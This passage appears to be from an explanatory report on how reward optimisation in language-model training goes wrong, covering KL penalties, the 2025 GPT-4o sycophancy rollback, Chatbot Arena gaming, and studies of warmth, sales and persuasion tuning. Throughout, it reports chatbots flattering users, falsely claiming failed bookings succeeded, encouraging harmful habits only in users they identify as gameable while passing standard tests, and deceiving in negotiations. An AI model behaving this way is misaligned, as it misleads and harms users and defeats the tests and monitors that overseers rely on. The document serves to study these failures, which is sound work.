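The theorem is also a more serious warning for companions than for adverts, because the worst case is worse. A bad advert can do only limited harm, since most readers ignore it and, in Meta's system, the advertiser has to approve it first. Someone who relies on a companion every night could become much worse off while still chatting as much as ever.

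### What a KL penalty can't stop

Like the first remedy, the KL penalty in the training objective discourages the model from changing anything that doesn't raise the reward. But it measures changes in the probability of texts, not in their effects on people. Suppose a reference model writes "free shipping" in one advert out of 20. A tuned model that wrote it in every advert, true or not, could be only 3 nats away from the reference model, well within the 10 nats that Ziegler's team allowed for cheerful stories.

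Gao and colleagues found that, in their experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The gold reward depended on how far the model had moved, and the penalty did not improve it at a given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. Imagine a tuned model that behaves exactly like the reference model, except that one reply in every t is a text that the reward model scores at t or more. Whatever the value of t, this raises the average reward by about 1 or more. The divergence it costs depends on how rare such texts were in the reference model:

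| Score t | Share of replies | Divergence if the chance of such a score was 1/t³ | Divergence if the chance was exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 nats | 0.68 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 1.00 nats |

The third column shows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of an extreme score shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The divergence falls towards zero as the scores become more extreme. A model could therefore get a huge average reward with almost no divergence by very occasionally writing something that the reward model greatly overrates, while the rest of its replies got no better. With the light tail in the last column, the divergence needed for the same gain does not fall towards zero.

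Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality has no upper limit, and errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, then weakening the penalty can raise true quality as far as we like. In the two open reward models they examined, scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of replies would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

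Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the falls Gao and colleagues measured, though OpenAI's reward models may have differed from the open ones. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely reason is that a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the reply. Suppose a reward model makes large errors only on mediocre replies and judges the rest perfectly. Even if those errors average zero, nearly all of the very highest scores will go to mediocre replies it has overrated. Capping the reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure but not this one.

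### How far have remedies moved the peak?

Training the proxy on more comparisons raises the peak gold reward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They explain this by suggesting that tuning resembles picking the best of many random draws. If quality is normally distributed, the best of m replies is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average, and the data can only help to pick among replies like those it covers.

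If the peak is proportional to √(log M), doubling Meta's 7 million pairs of adverts would raise it by about 2%. The theory also suggests that the best divergence to push to should grow in line with log M, so each doubling of the data would justify about 0.7 nats more. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

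Developers can also collect new comparisons on the tuned model's own replies and retrain the reward model, as Meta did for each version of its chat model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated this with small models. Over-optimisation decreased from one round to the next, but the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. Pooling may work less well in a live product, because the simulated judge's preferences never changed, whereas Meta's reward models went out of date within months.

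Combining several reward models helps only if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for J models whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models cuts the variance to 60% of a single model's, and averaging a hundred cuts it only to about 50%. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had already seen this limit in practice. Their ensembles reduced over-optimisation, especially when the members had been pretrained separately, but all the members shared some errors, which the language model still exploited. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding more members with a shared bias just brings the tuned model closer to the one that best fits the bias.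 Developers also can't detect a shared error from the scores alone, because, as Afrin and Shihab prove, a reply that every model overrates can get exactly the same scores as a reply that is really that good.

Much recent work replaces the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model judges which criteria a reply meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This reward can't exceed 1, so it has no heavy tail, but models still over-optimise it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and regularly graded it with the training judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

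Their remedy is to ignore a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick aimed at one criterion doesn't always work. The stronger judge's scores were as follows:

| | Peak, all criteria | Peak, about half dropped | Steps 400–600, all criteria | Steps 400–600, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

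Dropping criteria mostly slowed the decline and barely raised the peak, so a developer who could recognise the peak and stop there would gain little from dropping them. Each condition was run only once, so the small differences between peaks could be chance.

Training with a stronger judge gave better results in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). A model trained with a weak judge peaked at 0.293 on a separate medical benchmark, while one trained with a strong judge had reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. A panel of three leading models also checked the criteria that each judge had newly begun to mark as met during medical training. At the start, all three rejected 39% of the weak judge's new credits, and by the end they rejected 65%. For the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

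But when strong judges compared whole replies without a rubric, they preferred the model from before this training, even though the strong judge had guided the training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such judges, reports that they did so on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's replies had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, concise and relevant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would lead us to expect this pattern, although Mahmoud and colleagues have only correlational evidence that the rubrics' omissions caused it.

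### Narrow targets are easier to measure and leave more out

A narrow target is usually easier to measure than a broad one. Ziegler's team had much more success with happy text than with good summaries, a broader target. AdLlama's reward model shows that a narrow target doesn't guarantee accuracy. But a company can compare predicted clicks with real ones to find out when more training no longer increases clicks.

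A narrow target also leaves out more of what people value, and better measurement can make this worse. Aouad and colleagues' rule allows a company with more click data to move its model further from the reference model, which puts the qualities that clicks don't measure at greater risk. Truthfulness was one such quality in Microsoft's adverts.

The length of time a target covers also matters. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent gets a large reward for reaching its goal, but must then spend a long time elsewhere before it can try again. If the proxy also gives a twentieth of that reward for waiting at the step before the goal, the highest-scoring strategy is to wait there forever. An advert model can't do this because its task ends after one text. A companion trained on rewards from whole conversations might put off solving the user's problem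 if each extra message added a small reward and solving the problem ended the chat.

More click data, better click predictors and larger ensembles can all help a company find the point where clicks peak. The total of everything readers value may peak earlier, as on the imaginary platform, where the objective rose from 10 to 14.1 while the true total fell from 20 to 14.1. To notice such a decline, the company has to track some of what its target omits, such as false claims in adverts or companion users' later regret. It also has to be willing to stop while clicks or chats are still increasing.

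## What happens when users' approval is the reward?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that users had liked in tests but some of its own experts had found odd. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the chatbot had become far too flattering. OpenAI and its staff have said a good deal about the case, and experiments help explain why a reward based on users' approval can go wrong.

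### An update that passed its tests

The April update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

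OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report training a version without the thumbs reward, so we can't tell how much that reward contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also says the company already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals in training, so the new element may have been how OpenAI used them.

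Before the launch, OpenAI's A/B tests and its automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the users who had tried it.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff called the version that won the A/B test HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and staff set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. This differs from OpenAI's account, which says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

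HH reached all users on Friday 25 April. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday.

The A/B test may have missed the problem partly because people judge replies one at a time. A single compliment is pleasant, and a user has to see several before noticing that the chatbot compliments everything. An A/B test also compares a new version only with the current one, so a chatbot can become more flattering over several updates without any one change looking large. That may have happened here. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG, the March version that OpenAI had just restored.

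OpenAI then changed its launch rules, promising to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. The promise to act on testers' impressions addresses the mistake most directly. The plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is less convincing, because HH had also done well on daily return visits. Later feedback helps when users have learned something in the meantime, as the customers in Liang's simulated shop did, but someone who enjoys being flattered may keep coming back.

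### What happened to GPT-4o, and in court

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It validated users less and pushed back more against delusions, and outside researchers found it better at recognising mental health problems. Some users complained that it was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo setting a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI told outside developers that their access to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o would end on 16 February 2026, according to Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, an aggregator's page named after the Times article.

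By November 2025 OpenAI faced five lawsuits over users' deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, filed one of them in August. He had started discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March and died two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so that update played no part in his death. *Sycophancy* (Digitalic, July 2026) reported that the parents' suit would bring chatbot sycophancy before a jury. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Michael Carroll, July 2026) reported a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking.

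*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October 2026, alleging that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. A court could find that the company should have warned or protected users without deciding which part of the training caused the model's behavior.

### What human raters reward

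Chatbots were sycophantic long before April 2025. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

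To find out whether human raters had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a model to predict the rater's choice from these features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but raters also favored truthful replies. No feature changed the chance that a reply was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

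Even a preference this weak can have a large effect after training. Suppose raters choose agreeing replies over otherwise equal ones 56% of the time, which is a reward difference of 0.24 in the Bradley-Terry model. If the reference model agrees half the time, the ideal tuned model at β = 0.1 agrees 92% of the time. But if agreeing means saying something false, raters' preference for truth counts against agreeing, and the outcome depends on which preference is stronger.

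Both effects appeared when Sharma and colleagues studied the reward model behind Claude 2. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the user's misconception above a simple correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the reward model's bias toward sycophancy, because the corrections gave no explanation and the persuasive replies were the best of 4,096 drafts. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the false replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Using this reward model to pick the best of several drafts reduced some kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased others. The language model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so raters' choices at that stage can't be the only cause.

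### Agreement that isn't warranted

Measuring sycophancy takes more than counting how often a model agrees, because users are often right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) therefore counts only cases where a model endorses a false belief the user has revealed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) also include moral claims and users' opinions of themselves. They first judge whether a claim deserves correction, then check whether the reply challenges it.

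They used this method to re-examine three collections of human choices. The gap below, in percentage points, is how often people preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Source of the choices | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid raters | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
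| Annotators in five countries, chosen for diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

They argue that much of the favoured agreement was appropriate, so human feedback does not simply teach models to flatter. But the public voters, whose situation is closest to that of ChatGPT's users, often favoured agreement when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The annotators chosen for diverse values slightly preferred the reply that agreed less with such claims. The three groups saw different replies and had different instructions, so we can't attribute the contrast to the people alone.

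Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the effect of memory, which OpenAI had listed among the April changes. They gave 14 models a message containing a doubtful claim, with or without a one-paragraph user profile. Adding a profile that matched the user raised unwarranted agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference. Without profiles, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% when the writers seemed open to it.

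Such replies can affect what people do afterwards. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026) reports experiments in which people consulted a chatbot about conflicts with others. Those given a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair the conflict than those given a non-sycophantic one, possibly in part because its replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. Yet they trusted it more, rated its answers higher and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that judged the two chatbots by ratings and expected return visits would therefore have chosen the sycophantic one.

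### Learning whom to flatter

A chatbot trained for approval can also learn to treat some users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters on ratings from simulated users. Some wanted help with a harmful habit, and others wanted to book a ticket, discuss politics or decide whether to do something risky.

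In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users played by a language model, which also rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that needs examples labelled good or bad but doesn't need them in pairs, and started the next round with the new version.

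The original model had been trained for safety and behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Within a few rounds it began to encourage harmful habits and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The simulated users could not see that the bookings had failed, so they rewarded the false claims and penalised honest replies about the errors.

The researchers then made only some of the users with harmful habits gameable, meaning that these users would reward the chatbot for encouraging their habits. The rest preferred sound advice. Notes about each user, like those in a chatbot's memory, hinted at which kind they were. Even when only 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' habits and give the others sound advice.

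If encouragement raised a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowered anyone else's by 3, encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 2.88 points, but encouraging only the gameable 2% would raise it by 0.06. Training therefore rewards the chatbot for telling the two groups apart, using any clue that works. In one version of the experiment, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use this difference. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which users were gameable. There, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

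Standard tests mostly missed the change. Williams and colleagues ran two of Sharma's sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language. Scores often hardly moved even when every user in training had been gameable, and when only 2% had been, the scores matched the original model's. The tests used quiz questions, poems and unfinished sentences, which gave the chatbot no sign that it was talking to someone gameable. Reading ordinary conversations might not reveal the problem either, since if 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. A KL penalty wouldn't do much to prevent the problem. If encouragement went from one reply in a thousand to every reply, but only for 2% of users, the average divergence would rise by about 0.14 nats.

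When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply, but a monitor looking for openly malicious plans would probably have found few.

The experiment had no real users, and its designers created situations where bad behavior could win approval. For example, the booking tool always failed, and people who took the risky option always had a good time. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to identify gameable users if they exist, but not how many there are. In late 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to it. Both shares are far below 2%, although 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is still 560,000 people. We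 don't know whether people in either group rate replies differently from anyone else.

### When the public votes

Public voting is another way of making approval the target. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt and vote for one of two anonymous replies, and the site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. In April 2025 Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high Arena score, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) notes that nothing guaranteed that a model on the leaderboard would match the public one. It also found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site in March, and that the site let some companies publish only their best result.

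Publishing only the best result inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues, most of whom work for Cohere, a competitor of Meta's, submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. With a typical random error of about 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score roughly 20 points too high. This part of the problem concerns how companies report scores, since selective publishing can raise a model's rank without changing how the model behaves.

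To see how training for the Arena affects a model, researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different amounts of Arena data. They tested each copy on 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o to compare its replies with those of a standard Llama model.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
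| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain was specific to the Arena. That may be too strong, because such a test doesn't measure whether a model has become better at answering people's requests. The results do show that a model can climb the leaderboard without gaining general knowledge. Arena voters also tend to reward agreement with people who are morally in the wrong, so a company that trains on their votes may get a more sycophantic model along with a higher rank.

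### Can other signals keep approval in check?

The obvious reply is that approval was never meant to be the only reward. A thumbs-down often means that something really did go wrong, and a company can balance approval with other signals. Suppose that the reference model is equally likely to write an honest reply and a flattering one. The main reward scores the honest reply 1 point higher, and approval scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the company multiplies approval by a weight and adds it to the main reward, the ideal tuned model at β = 0.1 flatters this often:

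| Weight on approval | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flattering replies | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

A low weight does little harm here, which supports the reply. In Meta's experiment with hearts, helpfulness also fell much less at a weight of 0.1 than at 0.3. But behaviour can change suddenly as the weight rises, and weakening the main reward while keeping the weight fixed would have the same effect. This may be how several harmless-looking changes to GPT-4o added up to a harmful one.

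The figures in the table also depend on the main reward scoring the flattering reply lower than the other one. If it scored both replies equally, the tuned model would flatter 88% of the time even with a weight of only 0.1. Other signals can therefore counteract approval only where they penalise the flaw in the reply that users like.

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training set, making up as much as 75% of the examples in some runs. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, but the chatbots did better on the standard tests, so they looked safer than they were. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination. The filter often failed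 to remove these conversations, although its instructions classed hiding an error from the user as deception.

A language model used as a second judge may also reward agreement itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on criteria emphasising 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training on the opposite criteria. The effect is small, and the researchers deliberately chose values likely to produce it, but it came from criteria that sound benign.

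Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks that "including thumbs up data at all is risky" because we don't understand all the ways it can go wrong. Using only thumbs-down data is also a problem, as the booking experiment shows, because users may give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that honestly reports bad news. Approval seems safer as a way to find conversations to review than as a reward. If a company does train on it, giving it a low weight and testing separately for unwarranted agreement would both reduce the risk. That test should include realistic user profiles and break down results by type of user, since a model may answer the same question differently when it has information about the user.

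## Does tuning for warmth, sales or persuasion cost honesty?

A model that learns from users' approval may flatter them because flattery wins approval. It is less obvious why tuning a model to sound kind, make sales or change minds would make it less truthful, since a kind reply can be accurate and a good product can sell on its merits. Researchers have now tried all three targets, but most of their experiments measure accuracy, which isn't quite the same as honesty. A false statement is dishonest if the model contradicts it when asked plainly, but not if the model has the fact wrong.

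### Warm models made more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and then tested their factual accuracy. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies with more empathy and validation but the same content. They then trained the five models, which ranged from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. This was supervised fine-tuning, so there was no reward for pleasing anyone and no reward model to exploit.

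The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task, and the warm models got 7.43 percentage points more wrong on average. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst combinations of model and message. The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote:

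| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says she thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the model tuned for warmth sympathises and agrees.

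Standard tests would not have shown most of this. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on general knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A similar pattern appeared in *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback* (Scott and Roberts, 2026), which rewarded a model for replies likely to do well on Reddit. The model became funnier and more engaging and reasoned about as well as before, but its levels of toxicity and bias shifted.

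Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether shorter answers explained the errors. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters and the original models' averaged 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the error gap from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The most important control was a set of "cold" versions of three of the models, trained on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, neutral style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. If fine-tuning on these conversations were itself harmful, the cold models should have got worse too. Instructing the models to be warm, with no training, also tended to increase errors, but the increases were smaller and less consistent.

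One weakness is that the researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals, although they had instructed GPT-4o to preserve every fact. If some rewrites softened a correction, the models could have learned to soften corrections directly from the examples.

### Was it the warmth or the fine-tuning?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the warmth study lacked the right control. They rebuilt its training set on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and added a version that kept ChatGPT's original replies. They then trained three models with 8 billion parameters on each version. Averaging their results across the three models gives these changes in score, in percentage points:

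| Test | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | −3.3 | +5.0 |

Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage comes mainly from a mismatch between the long, casual conversations in training and the short factual questions in the tests.

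This seriously challenges the earlier result but doesn't overturn it. Two of the tests, TruthfulQA and MedQA, were multiple choice here, while Ibrahim and colleagues had asked for free-text answers, which give a model more room to soften the truth. Ibrahim's cold control also used larger models, which may degrade less under fine-tuning. Nobody had rewritten the original replies, so they may have differed from the warm ones in quality as well as tone.

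Shi and colleagues' second experiment fits their title less well. They trained the same models on 4,803 examples chosen to match the tests. In one version every reply was warm, while in the other the tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, firm when correcting a user, professional for medicine, and warm for emotional support. This time, training on only warm replies did little harm to scores on trivia and misconceptions, but it lowered the score on MASK, the test that comes closest to measuring honesty. MASK checks whether a model contradicts its answers to neutral questions when it is put under pressure, for instance by a request for an article proving that the Moon landing was a hoax.

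| Model | MASK score before | All replies warm | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

So warmth lowered honesty with one set of training examples but not with the other. Emotion did not always reduce honesty either. Adding an emotional sentence to the questions raised MASK scores by 5 to 24 points in all six models that Shi and colleagues tested. They did not test emotion together with a false belief, the combination that Ibrahim's models had handled worst.

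They also ran a small experiment that used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on empathy scores another language model gave its replies. Its empathy score for counselling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its trivia score fell from 35% to 29% and its MASK score from 26% to 20%. Most other scores barely moved. The drop on MASK was seven or eight questions out of 125 in a single training run, so chance could explain it. We therefore have much better evidence about training models to imitate warm text than about optimising them for warmth.

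### Selling to simulated customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models, a Llama and a Qwen, on what an audience chose. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, picked the one they preferred. The audience was not very realistic. For example, one of the simulated customers was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

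In one method, the model learned to imitate the version that won most votes. In the other, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. The instructions told it to stay faithful to the source throughout. El and Zou then had GPT-4o look for problems in texts about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. These are the shares of texts with each problem, before and after training on both choices and comments:

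| Problem | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 2.28% | 2.60% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Invented figures in speeches | 5.08% | 6.41% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Populist language in speeches | 23.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | 0.98% | 1.37% | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Invented figures in posts | 7.78% | 5.53% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

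The "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" in the paper's abstract comes from the first row and is about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. A different set of products could easily change the rate by that much. The error margins El and Zou report don't cover this variation, because they come from running GPT-4o's check three times on the same texts.

The largest changes are in the last row. After training for likes, posts with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49 for Qwen and fell from about 80 to 57 for Llama. Qwen's rise is too large to be due to chance, and Llama's fall probably is too.

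Except for social media, the abstract also pairs gains with harms from different models. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation. The gain came from the Llama model trained on choices alone, whose misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from the Llama model also trained on comments. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain with Qwen's rises of 22.3% in invented figures and 12.5% in populist language. The corresponding rises for that Llama model were 26.2% and 8.5%. The gains measure wins in direct contests with the untrained model, not increases in sales or votes, so a 6.3% gain means that the trained model won 56.3% of contests.

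El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, misrepresentation still rose by 18% and populist language by 19%. Invented figures in speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

Their measure of disinformation is narrow too. GPT-4o checked only for numbers that were missing from the source, so it would have missed false claims without numbers and flagged correct figures from elsewhere. One trained model did report 80 deaths in a bombing when the article reported at least 78. Another claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

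El and Zou also tested whether real people preferred the trained model's pitches by showing 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products. The participants chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. This supports the claim that the training made the pitches more appealing, but it doesn't show that false claims caused the appeal. The participants also didn't buy the products or learn which descriptions were accurate.

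The effect on honesty is clearer in bargaining, where a lie can directly raise the reward. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models play a buyer and a seller who exchanged price offers and messages. Each had a limit, the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for its share of the gains from trade, with a KL penalty. Another model rated its honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully open even against its own interest). Honesty fell by 0.35 points in trained buyers and by up to 0.72 in trained sellers. In one case, the average price after training the seller was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average.

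A trained buyer lost almost all of its price advantage when negotiations allowed only offers and no messages, so the advantage had come from what it wrote. Trained sellers relied more on aggressive offers. The models never met the same partner twice, so a bad reputation could not hurt a seller.

### More persuasion, more claims, more errors

The largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), had 76,977 adults in the UK each discuss one of 707 political issues with a chatbot meant to change their minds. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The team also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using a language model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

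The team trained Llama models of two sizes for persuasion in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The second used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts and sent the one the reward model scored highest. Chai's chatbot used the same method with four drafts.

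| Training | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model for persuasion | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |

The reward model raised the small Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of the far larger GPT-4o, with a small but real drop in accuracy. Accuracy differed much more between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed between them, so we can't attribute this difference to training for persuasion. Instructions alone could have a similar effect. When the team told the newer version to argue with facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were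 accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

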